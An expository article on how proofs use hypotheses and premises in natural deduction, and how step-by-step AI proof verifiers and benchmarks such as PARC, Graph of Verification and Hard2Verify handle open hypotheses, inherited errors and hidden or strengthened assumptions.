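# What Step-by-Step Proof Checking Misses: Faulty Assumptions, Undischarged Hypotheses and Proofs by Contradiction

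## How a proof uses premises and hypotheses

A mathematical proof is a list of statements that leads from things already accepted to a conclusion, with a reason for each statement. People usually check a long proof line by line, asking whether each statement follows from the earlier ones it relies on. AI verifiers that check single steps work in much the same way. This method is good at catching algebra mistakes and invalid inferences. But every line can follow from the lines before it while the argument as a whole proves nothing, or proves less than its last line asserts. Much of the trouble comes from statements that the writer assumes temporarily and must later drop.

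### Steps, premises and hypotheses

A step is one statement in an argument, together with the reason for it. A premise of the step is an earlier statement, or a fact given in the problem, that the step relies on. For example, in the step "n is even because n is a multiple of 6", the premise is "n is a multiple of 6".

A hypothesis is a statement that the writer supposes for the sake of argument, such as "suppose n is odd". The writer does not have to prove it, but uses it to find out what would follow, and must later state what this established. To discharge a hypothesis is to apply a rule that ends its use, for example by concluding "if n is odd, then n² is odd", which holds whether or not n is odd. Until then the hypothesis is open, and later statements may depend on it.

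One statement can be both a hypothesis and a premise. "n is odd" is a hypothesis of the argument, and it becomes a premise of the next line as soon as that line relies on it. What differs is the reach. A premise matters to the step that cites it. A hypothesis matters to everything that descends from it, at any number of removes, including lines that cite only other lines and never mention it. "Assumption" is the widest word of the three and covers anything that a writer takes without proof, whether as a declared hypothesis or slipped in unsaid. (Usage varies between textbooks: many write "assumption" or "supposition" for a hypothesis, and some write "cancel" for "discharge".)

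The modern account of this kind of reasoning is called natural deduction. Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski independently published versions of it in 1934, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction*. Jaśkowski was responding to his teacher Jan Łukasiewicz, who had pointed out in 1926 that mathematicians make "arbitrary assumptions" and see where they lead, rather than arguing from logical axioms, as Hazen and Pelletier (2014) recount in *Gentzen and Jaśkowski Natural Deduction*.

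The scope of a hypothesis is the part of a proof in which the writer may use it. In ordinary mathematical prose, scopes are mostly unmarked. The Lean community's *Natural Deduction for Propositional Logic*, a textbook chapter from the users of a language for computer-checked proofs, gives the example of a paragraph that begins "Let x be any number less than 100". If the next paragraph begins by supposing that x is greater than 100, readers understand that the first supposition no longer applies. Jaśkowski marked the scope of a supposition by drawing a box around the part of the proof that depends on it, which logicians now call a subproof. Once the box is complete, no line inside it can justify a line outside. The Open Logic Project's *Basic rules for TFL*, a chapter on the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", has the same restriction and shows that without it one could prove any sentence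 from any other.

### Writing the context down

Boxes are one way to keep track of hypotheses. Another is to write them next to every statement. The context of a statement is the set of open hypotheses under which the writer has derived it, and the usual letter for it is the Greek capital Γ (gamma). A statement written with its context is a sequent:

Γ ⊢ A

The notation "Γ ⊢ A" reads "A follows from Γ". For example, "n is odd ⊢ n² is odd" means that n² is odd on the hypothesis that n is odd. Commas separate hypotheses, so "Γ, A" means the hypotheses in Γ together with the hypothesis A. If nothing is to the left of the sign, as in "⊢ A", the proof establishes A without any hypotheses.

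A sequent can be correct even when the statements to the left of ⊢ are false. For example, "n is odd ⊢ n² is odd" is correct even if n is 4. Supposing a statement A is therefore never a mistake in itself. It establishes only A ⊢ A, that A follows from A, which holds for any A, however absurd.

In 1936, Gentzen published a version of natural deduction in which every line is a sequent. Copying out all the hypotheses on each line is tedious, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021) credits a 1957 textbook by Patrick Suppes with the idea of listing their line numbers instead. In both forms, the context of an ordinary step combines the contexts of all its premises. A step that discharges a hypothesis combines them in the same way and then removes that hypothesis.

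### A worked proof

Here is a proof that if n² is even, then n is even. Throughout, n and k are integers. An even number has the form 2k, and an odd number has the form 2k + 1. The proof takes as known that every integer is even or odd, but not both.

| Line | Context Γ | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n is odd | n is odd | hypothesis |
| 2 | n is odd | n = 2k + 1 for some k | line 1, meaning of "odd" |
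| 3 | n is odd | n² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1 | line 2, algebra |
| 4 | n is odd | n² is odd | line 3, meaning of "odd" |
| 5 | none | if n is odd, then n² is odd | lines 1 to 4; discharges line 1 |
| 6 | n² is even | n² is even | hypothesis |
| 7 | n² is even | n² is not odd | line 6; no integer is both |
| 8 | n² is even | n is not odd | lines 5 and 7 |
| 9 | n² is even | n is even | line 8; every integer is one or the other |
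| 10 | none | if n² is even, then n is even | lines 6 to 9; discharges line 6 |

Line 1 introduces a hypothesis, so there is nothing to verify. Line 2 applies the definition of "odd". Line 3 squares 2k + 1 to get 4k² + 4k + 1, then factors 2 out of the first two terms to get the form in the table. Line 4 follows because that number is twice an integer plus one.

The premise of line 4 is the equation in line 3, which does not include the supposition that n is odd. A reader who saw only those two lines would agree that line 4 follows from line 3 but could not tell that both depend on that supposition. Only the context column shows the dependence.

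At line 5 the hypothesis moves out of the context and becomes the "if" part of the statement. This leaves the context empty, so the writer can use the result later under different hypotheses. Line 8 uses it under the hypothesis that n² is even. If n were odd, n² would be odd by line 5, but line 7 rules that out. Line 7 has the context "n² is even" and line 5 adds no hypotheses, so the context of line 8 is also "n² is even". Line 10 discharges that hypothesis.

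A strict logician would add one more entry to the table. Line 2 asserts only that some suitable k exists, but line 3 calculates with k as if it were a particular number. This implicitly adds the hypothesis "let k be such a number". Mathematicians constantly use hypotheses of this kind and almost never write them down. According to *Natural Deduction for First Order Logic*, the hypothesis about k can be discharged only if k appears neither in the conclusion nor in any other open hypothesis. The proof meets that condition at line 4, because "n² is odd" contains no k.

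### The rules that remove a hypothesis

Most discharging in ordinary mathematics uses one of three rules. A → B means "if A, then B", ¬A means "not A", A ∨ B means "A or B", and ⊥ stands for a contradiction.

Conditional proof is the rule behind lines 5 and 10. Suppose A, derive B, and conclude "if A, then B":

If Γ, A ⊢ B, then Γ ⊢ A → B.

In a proof by contradiction, the writer supposes A, derives two statements that contradict each other, and concludes that A is false:

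If Γ, A ⊢ ⊥, then Γ ⊢ ¬A.

Line 8 of the table could have been derived as follows. We keep the hypothesis "n² is even" open and also suppose that n is odd. The algebra of lines 2 to 4 still works, since an extra hypothesis never invalidates a derivation, and it leads to n² being odd. This contradicts the first hypothesis, so we have "n² is even, n is odd ⊢ ⊥". Discharging the second hypothesis gives line 8, "n² is even ⊢ n is not odd".

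The contradiction shows only that the two hypotheses cannot both hold, so the writer chooses which one to reject. Discharging "n² is even" instead would have given "n is odd ⊢ n² is not even", which is equally correct. In either case, the other hypothesis stays in the context, and the conclusion holds only under it.

There is also a version that starts from a negation. Suppose ¬A, reach a contradiction, and conclude A:

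If Γ, ¬A ⊢ ⊥, then Γ ⊢ A.

Jaśkowski's system had this stronger form. Intuitionistic logic, which does not accept that every statement is either true or false, allows only the weaker one. Most working mathematicians use both without noticing which one they are using.

Proof by cases needs a statement that at least one of two things holds. Suppose one and derive C, then suppose the other and derive C again, and conclude C:

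If Γ ⊢ A ∨ B, and Γ, A ⊢ C, and Γ, B ⊢ C, then Γ ⊢ C.

For instance, a proof that n² + n is even for every integer n can start by writing it as n(n + 1). Every integer is even or odd. If n is even, the product has an even factor. If n is odd, then n + 1 is even, and the product again has an even factor. Each supposition holds only within its own case, and the conclusion depends on neither. The statement that the two cases cover every integer is also a premise, and it needs its own support.

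### Statements about every n

Line 10 is about one number n, of which the proof assumed nothing except that it is an integer. Since n could have been any integer, the result holds for all of them. The rule is:

If Γ ⊢ A(n), and n does not occur in any hypothesis in Γ, then Γ ⊢ for every n, A(n).

Here A(n) is any statement about n. The context of line 10 is empty, so the condition holds and the proof may add line 11: for every integer n, if n² is even, then n is even.

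Line 4 shows what the condition is for. Its statement is "n² is odd", and its context contains "n is odd". Without the condition one could go from there to "every integer has an odd square", still on the hypothesis that n is odd. Discharging the hypothesis would give "if n is odd, then every integer has an odd square", and putting 1 for n would prove that every integer has an odd square. The square of 2 is 4. The generalization went wrong because n was no longer an arbitrary number at line 4, and only the context records that. (A hypothesis such as "every integer n is even or odd" does no harm, since n there is not the name of any particular number.)

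Conditions like this are easy to get wrong, even for logicians. Some textbooks tried a shortcut that replaces subproofs with two rules. The first lets you infer "a has property A" from "some x has property A", and the second lets you infer "every x has property A" from "a has property A". Without restrictions on a, the two rules together let you infer "every number is prime" from "some number is prime". Suitable restrictions exist, but they took a while to find. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Irving Copi's 1954 textbook went through several editions with different incorrect versions of the rules.

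### What a verifier has to see

Neither of the rules in the last two sections is faulty, but they fit poorly with the idea that a step follows from its premises. Hazen and Pelletier even call it "lunatic" to speak of inference here. In proof by cases, two subproofs, each with its own hypothesis, support the conclusion C, and a reader has to check that C was derived inside each one. If one looks only at the statements involved, the rule seems to infer C from two copies of C, with "A or B" serving no purpose. The rule for "every n" looks even worse, since it appears to pass from one instance to all of them, which they say "sounds simply invalid".

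Alonzo Church, one of the founders of modern logic, noted the same feature in 1956 and considered it a drawback. He thought a rule that turns "B follows from A" into a statement was less elementary than the usual rules of inference, and his own definition of a logical system did not allow it. He granted that it matches how mathematicians argue. Because of this feature, the verdict on a step can depend on how much of the proof is available to the person or program checking it.

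In a step-independent check, the verifier sees only one step and its premises. For line 4 of the table, it sees the equation in line 3 and the claim that n² is odd. It does not see the context column, the rest of the proof or the problem the proof is meant to solve.

In a whole-solution check, the verifier reads the problem and the complete proof together. It can therefore compare what the proof establishes with what the problem requires, and follow a hypothesis from the line that introduces it to the line that discharges it. But it also has to search the entire proof for errors.

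In a structural check, the verifier examines which lines each step cites, where each hypothesis opens and closes, and how the argument divides into cases. It looks for hypotheses still open at the end, citations that reach into a finished subproof, missing cases and circular reasoning, but it does not re-examine each inference. If an algebra mistake had changed line 3 to n² = 4k² + 1, a structural check would pass the proof, but a step-independent check of line 3 should catch the error. If the writer had stopped at line 9 and concluded that n is even, every step would still follow from its premises, but the structural check would find the hypothesis from line 6 still open.

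## Checking each step against its premises alone

A program that checks steps separately splits the solution into steps, works out which earlier statements each step relies on (its premises), gives a verifier only the step and its premises, and combines the verdicts. The verifier is usually a large language model, but it can also be a logic solver or a person. Usually, the solution passes only if every step does.

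The verifier normally takes the premises as true, and there is a good argument for this. If a solution contains false statements, the premises of the earliest one are all true. A valid step from true premises can't lead to a false statement, so that step must be faulty, and a verifier that made no mistakes would reject it without questioning any premise. The argument requires every statement to be true or false outright. This doesn't restrict calculations, but it is a serious restriction for proofs, where a line such as "n is odd", written under a supposition about an arbitrary n, is neither.

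### Steps that cite their premises

Finding the premises is easy if the solution names them. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) had a language model write its solutions in a numbered format called Natural Program. The model first lists the facts in the question as #1, #2 and so on. Each step then gets the next number and cites the statements it uses, as in "#5 (by #1, #4)". To check a step, the model reads only that step and the statements it cites, then answers yes or no to whether the step follows from them.

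The researchers tested GPT-3.5-turbo, which ran ChatGPT at the time and is now long out of date, on 50 valid and 50 flawed solutions for each of six sets of problems. When given a whole solution at once, the model approved nearly everything. It recognised 97% of the valid solutions and 7% of the flawed ones, for an average of 52%, which is close to chance. When it checked each step separately against only the premises cited for that step, it recognised 85% of the valid solutions and 54% of the flawed ones, for an average of 69%.

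Ling and colleagues blamed the poor results on irrelevant statements distracting the model. When they kept the separate checks but showed all the earlier statements each time, the average fell from 69% to 57%. It fell to 53% when they instead kept the short premise lists but removed the one worked example from the prompt. So trimming the context helped this model, but only when the prompt included a worked example. On one task, joining the last letters of a list of words, separate checks still caught only 6% of the flawed solutions, because each step depends on all the earlier ones and none can be left out.

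### Finding the premises afterwards

Most solutions do not cite anything. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, recover the premises from an ordinary solution, a method they abbreviate to PARC. They define the premises of a step as a set of earlier steps that is both sufficient and minimal. Write sᵢ for the i-th step, Pᵢ for its premises, and F(s | P) = 1 if P is enough to verify s, and 0 if it is not. Then:

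F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1, and F(sᵢ | Pᵢ without sⱼ) = 0 for every sⱼ in Pᵢ.

The question counts as step 0, so its facts can be premises too. In the worked proof above, the premises of line 8 are lines 5 and 7, since neither is enough alone.

A step can have more than one minimal set of premises. Line 4, "n² is odd", follows from the equation in line 3, but a verifier who knows that odd numbers have odd squares could also check it from line 1. Only the second set contains the supposition that n is odd, and the definition gives no reason to choose it over the first.

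The researchers tried two ways of finding premises. In the "aggregative" version, the model sees the question and all the steps so far, and lists the latest step's premises at once. In the "dyadic" version, it decides separately whether each earlier step is a premise. The number of queries grows with the square of the number of steps, so a 20-step solution has 190 pairs to check. On correct solutions to grade-school problems, GPT-4o's recall (the share of true premises it found) rose from 94% with the aggregative version to 99% with the dyadic version. But its precision (the share of its choices that were true premises) fell from 89% to 75%, because the model often included premises of premises.

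The full algorithm makes three passes:

1. The model finds the premises of every step.
2. The model looks for errors in each step by answering two separate questions. It first sees the step alone and checks any calculation in it. It then sees the step with the question and the premises, and judges whether the step follows. The prompt includes the instruction "You should not check whether the premises are correct, assume they are correct."
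3. A program follows the links between steps. If a step passed but one of its premises is wrong, the program labels it an accumulation error, or inherited error. (Earlier datasets mostly ignored everything after the first mistake.)

To test this, the researchers built a dataset of 607 solutions called PERL. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the solutions to problems from four collections, which range from grade-school arithmetic to competition mathematics. Of the solutions, 203 reached the right answer and 214 did not. The other 190 started out correct, and GPT-4o then inserted an error and adjusted the later steps to match. These planted errors were easier to find than natural ones. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers inspected 71 samples and disagreed with 4 of its premise labels and 5 of its error labels. By those labels, 764 steps contained an error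 of their own, and 741, about half of the bad steps, followed from their premises but inherited an earlier error.

The larger models were good at finding premises. Across the four collections, recall was 96% to 98% for Llama 3.1 70B and 90% to 94% for GPT-4o, but only 60% to 73% for the small Qwen 2.5 7B. These models all date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so their scores are more useful for comparing methods than for judging what a verifier can do today.

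In the main result, checking each step against its premises alone improved the labelling of steps as correct, wrong or inherited by 6 to 16 percentage points over having the same model read the question and every step so far. Individual results varied more widely. Qwen 2.5 72B improved from 63% to 81% on the grade-school problems, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 60% to 55% on the competition problems.

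Much of the gain comes from the third pass. On wrong solutions to grade-school problems, GPT-4o went from identifying 48% of the steps with their own errors to 55%, a modest improvement. For inherited errors, it went from 13% to 45%. But GPT-4o does not judge those in the new method, since the program finds them by following links. A fairer baseline would let the model judge each step in full context and then run the same third pass. (Llama 3.1 70B did improve by 14 points on steps with their own errors, so better judgement explains part of the gain.)

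Checking each step against its premises alone also leads the verifier to reject more correct steps. On fully correct solutions to the competition problems, accuracy fell from 99% to 92% for GPT-4o and from 96% to 78% for Llama 3.1 70B.

### The case for separate checks

Language models do not reliably check every step when they have many to check. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Graph of Verification*, showed this with a puzzle that needs only addition. It starts with a row of random four-digit numbers. Adding each neighbouring pair gives a shorter row, and this repeats until one number is left. In about half the puzzles, the researchers changed one digit in one of the sums.

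A puzzle with five starting numbers has ten sums. When Qwen 2.5 72B received all ten at once and was told to examine each one, it accepted every correct puzzle but located the error in only 23% of the faulty ones, even though its written answer looked like a sum-by-sum check. When it received one sum at a time, it accepted 98% of the correct puzzles and located 98% of the errors. The gap depends on the number of sums. In the later conference version, Fang and colleagues found almost no difference for a single sum. With 28 sums, the combined score for accepting correct puzzles and locating errors was 50 out of 100 for checking the whole puzzle at once and 98 for checking each sum separately.

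Separate checks have practical advantages too. When a step is rejected, the reader knows where to look. Each input is short, even if the proof is long. Because each check assumes its premises, the checks can all run at the same time. Graph of Verification loses this last advantage because it goes through the steps in order and stops at the first error.

When the solution is ordinary prose, Fang and colleagues drop the short premise lists because they argue that extracting premises from prose is too fragile. They treat each paragraph as one step and show the model the problem and all the earlier paragraphs, under the heading "Correct Preceding Steps", so the check is no longer strictly step-independent.

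ProcessBench is a set of AI-written solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. On its competition problems, Qwen 2.5 72B scored 61 when it read the whole solution at once, 67 with PARC and 75 with Graph of Verification. On grade-school problems, it scored slightly lower with PARC than when it read the whole solution. The comparison is rough because the PARC figures come from a public rebuttal by its developers, since the code was not available. Still, it suggests that these models benefited mainly from judging one thing at a time, and less from having the rest of the solution hidden.

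This method also raises false alarms. On olympiad problems, it increased the share of errors that Llama 3.3 70B located from 31% to 57%, but reduced the share of correct solutions it accepted from 90% to 65%. The strict rule for combining verdicts makes false alarms more likely as solutions get longer. In *Checking reasoning steps*, a tutorial from the research organisation Ought, a model rated the four steps of a correct answer about sharing cookies as 76%, 57%, 51% and 83% likely to be right, which multiply to an 18% chance for the whole answer. Even a verifier that wrongly rejected only 2% of correct steps would reject nearly two thirds of correct 50-step proofs, if its mistakes were independent.

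### Handing the steps to a solver

Three systems use a logic program to check each step, but they still need a language model to translate the step into a formal language first.

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) turns each step into its own small theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. GPT-4o writes the theorem, including its hypotheses, and a separate model makes up to 16 attempts to prove it. In one example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the step concludes that the original price was $36. The theorem is that if the sale price is 14.40 and equals 0.4 times the original price, then the original price is 36. Lean guarantees this implication but not the figure of 0.4, which GPT-4o worked out from the question.

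Each step ends in one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or not proved. A small neural network turns the sequence of states into a score for the solution. Out of 43,652 steps, 30,809 became valid Lean statements, and 25,017 of those were proved. But proving a step is only weak evidence that the whole solution is correct. 57% of proved steps came from solutions with the right final answer, compared with 40% of steps whose proof failed. This is partly because a wrong solution can consist mostly of correct steps. Translation is another weakness, as a model that compared the theorems with the original steps rated 19% of the theorems a poor match.

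VeriCoT (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) keeps a growing set of accepted formulas. For each new step, a solver tests whether the set implies or contradicts it. If it does neither, a language model looks for a missing premise in the source text or in common sense. For example, "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" does not follow from his being born in 2005 until the system adds a rule connecting age to birth year. This makes unstated premises visible, which the other methods do not attempt. But few solutions pass. On questions about tax law, 15% did, and 87% of those had the right answer, compared with 80% of all solutions.

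*Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MATP, a system that tests each step against the facts given in the problem instead of the preceding steps. A theorem prover labels each step as provable, refutable or unknown. The system then looks for a set of provable steps that together imply the conclusion. On 10,830 solutions from ten models, MATP beat prompted language models by more than 42 points at judging steps. However, it retries its translation for the prover whenever the result disagrees with the known answer, so it is suited to problems that come with one.

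### What a missed premise does

Ling and colleagues give an example in which it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The model correctly subtracts to get 0.46 inches but cites only the second fact, so the checker rejects the step. They count this as a success because the citation was wrong, but it is a false alarm for anyone who wants to know whether the mathematics is right.

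In PARC, a false alarm also affects later steps, because the third pass marks the steps that depend on the rejected one. The average solution had about seven steps, and its longest chain of dependence ran through about six, so wrongly rejecting a step near the start can cause almost every later step to be marked. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore prioritize recall over precision when identifying premises, because a step can still be verified with an extra premise but may not be verifiable if one is missing.

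An average solution had about 11 links between steps and premises. If misses were independent, a model with 95% recall would find all 11 only 57% of the time. Yet giving GPT-4o the reference premises instead of those it had identified itself barely changed its accuracy (from 80% to 79% on one collection and from 79% to 83% on another). Many of the missed premises therefore cannot have affected the verdict.

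One likely reason is that the model supplies the missing premise itself. Suppose a verifier checks line 8 of the worked proof, "n² is not odd, so n is not odd", without line 5. A capable model would probably accept the step, because it can fill in the fact that odd numbers have odd squares. But line 8 is then not linked to line 5, so if line 5 were wrong, the third pass would not mark line 8 as affected.

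People also overlook what is missing. Ought (2020) ran an experiment in which each judge saw one step of an argument about a film review they had not read. An expert who had read the review supported a true or false claim about it with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against the claim. The judges then rated their steps, assuming that the supporting claims were true. An argument passed only if all of its steps did.

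The test used 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. With the best settings, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and only 1 of the false ones. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and small changes to them made a large difference. With a more ordinary cut-off, 9 false claims passed, and in 8 of these the judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread despite a ban in China. The supporting claims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. None of them connected the excitement to the politics, and the reviewer was actually pleased about the film's artistic side.

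Some false claims passed because a quotation looked convincing until one read the rest of the review. Mathematics is safer in this respect, since adding true statements never invalidates a valid deduction. But a step in a proof can have the same kind of gap as the missing link between politics and excitement.

### Steps that only suppose something

None of the algorithms above has a category for a step that only introduces a hypothesis, such as line 1 of the worked proof. The table shows what their rules imply for such a step, and whether the hypothesis is available when checking later steps.

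| Method | "Suppose n is odd" | What later steps see |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Program | gets a yes or no, with nothing to cite | the hypothesis, if they cite it |
| PARC | may fail, since the prompt lists "unsupported assumptions" as errors | the hypothesis, if it is a direct premise |
| Graph of Verification, single statements | fails if checked as a fact, which stops the process | the hypothesis, if it is a direct premise |
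| Graph of Verification, paragraphs | gets a verdict alongside the rest of its paragraph | all earlier text, with no sign of which hypotheses are still open |
| Safe | probably needs no check | whatever hypotheses GPT-4o writes into their theorems |
| VeriCoT | is not implied, so the system looks for support | every formula added so far |
| MATP | is unknown or refutable | only the facts given in the problem |

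When premise lists are short, the hypothesis usually drops off them after a step or two, as it has by line 4 of the worked proof. The pairwise version of PARC tended to include premises of premises, so it might have kept the hypothesis on the list, but including them counts as a mistake under the definition of a premise.

VeriCoT and MATP mishandle temporary assumptions in opposite ways. The earlier proof that n² + n is always even first supposes that n is even and then that n is odd. VeriCoT's algorithm has no operation that removes a formula, so if it accepts "n is even" for the first case, the start of the second case contradicts it and the system reports an error. MATP never adds the supposition. Inside the first case, "n is even" is not provable from the facts of the problem, so MATP labels a valid line "unknown". MATP also deletes sentences containing words such as "contradict" before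 it starts, which removes the line that a proof by contradiction depends on.

Safe comes closest to recording the context, because a Lean theorem includes its own hypotheses. If GPT-4o writes "n is odd" into the theorem for line 4, the proved result is a correct sequent. But the network that scores the solution receives only the four states, and no part of the system compares the hypotheses of one theorem with those of the next.

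## False, hidden and strengthened assumptions

A proof can go wrong through its assumptions even if the writer never supposes anything for the sake of argument. A step may rely on an earlier line that is false, depend on a fact that the proof never states, or use an earlier result in a stronger form than the writer proved. A verifier that takes the premises of each step as given can accept steps with any of these problems.

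### Errors that later steps inherit

Suppose a theatre has 17 rows of 6 seats and a balcony with 38 more. Half of all the seats are on sale, at $9 each with $5 off, and the problem is to find how much the theatre will take if it sells them all. The following solution contains one mistake.

| Line | Statement | Reason | Is it true? | Does it follow from its premises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rows have 112 seats | 17 × 6 | no, 102 | no |
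| 2 | The theatre has 150 seats | line 1, plus 38 | no, 140 | yes |
| 3 | The number of seats is even | line 2 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 75 seats are on sale | half of line 2 | no, 70 | yes |
| 5 | Each ticket costs $4 | $9 less $5 | yes | yes |
| 6 | The theatre takes $300 | lines 4 and 5 | no, $280 | yes |

Line 1 contains the only mistake. It makes lines 2, 4 and 6 false, although their arithmetic is correct. Line 3 happens to be true, since 140 is also even, but the solution does not justify it. Line 5 does not use the number of seats, so the mistake does not affect it.

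A step-independent check should reject line 1 and accept the rest, which is enough to reject the solution. But if it misses the error in line 1, no later line will reveal the error, because 75 × $4 is $300.

Someone reading the whole solution may still catch an error they missed in line 1. If the problem also mentions that the theatre seats 140 people, the reader could notice that line 2 contradicts this, but might then report line 2 as the source of the error. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to correct for this in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*. Their method checks whether the problem and the earlier text support each block of a solution, and whether that block is a valid basis for the next. If a block is supported but is not a valid basis for the next, the method splits the two blocks into smaller steps and checks again. A language model then compares the possible sources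 of the error.

Wang and colleagues prove that the second question never delays the first alarm and sometimes brings it forward. This is a modest result, since a second reason to raise an alarm can only make alarms come sooner. An earlier alarm can also point to the wrong place. If a correct block comes just before a faulty one, the answer to the second question is "no" for the correct block. Wang and colleagues include the later stages because of this ambiguity.

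### Which steps count as wrong

To measure how well a verifier finds errors, someone first has to decide which lines of a solution are wrong. One convention, used in ProcessBench, is to mark only the first wrong step, which is line 1 in the theatre solution. Annotators then don't have to decide how to label a step that follows from a false one, but the labels contain no information about later steps.

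In the proof benchmark *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), experts record the first fatal error, which makes the whole proof invalid, and separately list any recoverable errors, which are local defects that do not necessarily invalidate it. A proof counts as fully correct only if it has neither kind of error.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is much stricter and counts any step that rests on a wrong step as wrong. School examiners often give marks for correct working after a slip, which they call "error carried forward", but the *Hard2Verify* guidelines forbid this. In the guidelines' example, a solution states that 1 + 1 = 3, then adds 5 to get 8. Both steps count as wrong, although 3 + 5 is 8. Under this rule, only line 5 of the theatre solution counts as correct, and even line 3, which is true, counts as wrong.

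Other conventions fall between these two. Mukherjee and colleagues gave inherited errors their own label, as described earlier. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, a step that follows an error can still count as correct if it only restates or organises what came before. If it uses the error to reach a new conclusion, it is wrong, and annotators give it the same error type as the original where possible. For example, if a solution falsely claims that a dog barks in the recording and later chooses an answer because of the bark, annotators label the later step as another error about which sounds are present, not as a reasoning error.

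*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) includes a grading prompt that forbids the model from checking steps that rely on a critical error. The model must still check independent parts of the proof, such as the other cases in a proof by cases. In the theatre solution, line 5 would be the only later line left to check.

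### How Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify

The researchers took 80 problems from ten recent competitions or problem lists, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, a competition for university students. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to write step-by-step solutions without web search or other tools. After removing broken outputs and solutions made up of a few very dense steps, they had 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, so a verifier cannot just compare the last line with an answer key. The models made the errors while trying to solve the problems, whereas some earlier benchmarks relied on errors that a model had inserted into correct solutions.

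The labelling took more than 500 hours. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. One annotator graded each solution, which took 90 minutes on average, and the solution then went through three rounds of review. Annotators could compare solutions with the official ones but had to accept other valid approaches. Whenever a step used a theorem or an earlier result, they had to check that all its conditions held and that the solution applied it correctly.

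A missing case is awkward to label, because the error is in something the solution does not contain. If the whole proof omits a case, annotators mark its last step as wrong. If an intermediate result omits one, they mark the step that states the result and everything that depends on it. The guidelines illustrate this with a proof about all real numbers that treats positive and negative numbers separately, but proves the positive case only for whole numbers. (The example also omits zero, which the guidelines do not mention. By their own rule, the last step would be wrong for that reason too.)

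In the end, 1,080 steps were correct and 780 were wrong. The published percentages imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were entirely correct, so the other 158 each have a first error. The remaining 622 wrong steps come after those first errors, and the labels don't show which of them contain new mistakes and which only inherit old ones.

The choice of convention therefore greatly affects a verifier's score. A verifier that rejects only the first wrong step in each flawed solution would locate first errors perfectly but catch only 20% of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify*. A step-independent check has this problem even if it never misjudges an inference, unless a final pass like PARC's marks the inherited errors.

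In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested several verifiers on *Hard2Verify*. In one version, GPT-5.4 mini saw only the problem and a single step, without the step's premises. It caught fewer wrong steps and raised more false alarms than a version that judged one step at a time with the whole solution in view. They point out that the isolated version had no way to mark a step wrong for relying on an earlier error. This explains some of the missed errors, but not the extra false alarms, which probably came from steps that looked unsupported without the lines before them.

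Judging every step can also help a verifier find the first error. When Pandit and colleagues asked GPT-5 to name the first wrong step directly, its combined score for locating errors and accepting correct solutions was 70 out of 100. When they asked it to judge every step and took the first one it rejected, the score was 76. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52 to 63, but several weaker models got worse.

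### Using more than was proved

The theatre solution carries a false statement unchanged from one line to the next. A writer can also prove a true statement and then misstate it in a later step, making it false.

Barkallah and colleagues found an example in an AI-written solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO, which is about functions on the rational numbers. The solution establishes that a certain set of numbers, S, cannot contain both d and −d. The proof of a later lemma uses this result as if it meant that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign.

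The second statement is stronger. If all nonzero elements of S have the same sign, then S cannot contain both d and −d for any nonzero d, but the converse is false. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement because it contains neither −1 nor 2, yet its elements have different signs. The two statements would be equivalent if d and −d were the only nonzero numbers S could contain, which may be why the change is easy to overlook.

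In general, the writer proves A and later relies on a stronger statement B that A does not imply. The proof of A and the deductions from B can all be valid, but the writer has wrongly treated B as already proved. A verifier that checks each step independently can catch this error if it sees the original wording of A and compares it with B. If the later step opens with "we have shown that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign" and the verifier takes this as a premise, it cannot detect the error.

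In this case, the verifier had the earlier result in its original form next to the lemma's proof, and rejected the lemma.

Pandit and colleagues describe a similar mistake in a solution by Gemini 2.5 Pro to a problem from the 2023 IMO shortlist. The solution made a general claim but proved it for only one input. An annotator objected that the equality "holds only at one point" and so "coefficients need not match". For example, x² and 2x − 1 are equal when x = 1 but are different polynomials. To conclude that the coefficients match, the solution needed to show that the two sides are equal for every x, or at least for more values of x than the degree of the polynomials. A verifier based on ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the generalisation.

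The same verifier also accepted a proof by cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 had left out a case. The proof depended on the unstated and unproved claim that its cases covered every possibility.

### Premises that the proof never states

Hidden premises are hard to find because the verifier has to detect that something is missing. Suppose a solution goes from x² = 3x to x = 3 by dividing both sides by x. This is valid only if x is not 0. A verifier may have learned this rule and still accept the step, especially if x is not 0 in most problems of this kind.

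Theoria is a system that tries to make such gaps visible by changing the format of the proof. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, have a language model rewrite each solution as a sequence of states. A state is a list of what the solution has established so far, together with a slot for the answer. Each step changes the state and gives exactly one type of justification:

- A citation is a theorem, definition or other known rule.
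- A computation is a calculation, such as simplifying an expression.
- A "problem given" is a fact stated directly in the problem. If a fact merely follows from the problem, it needs a citation or computation instead.

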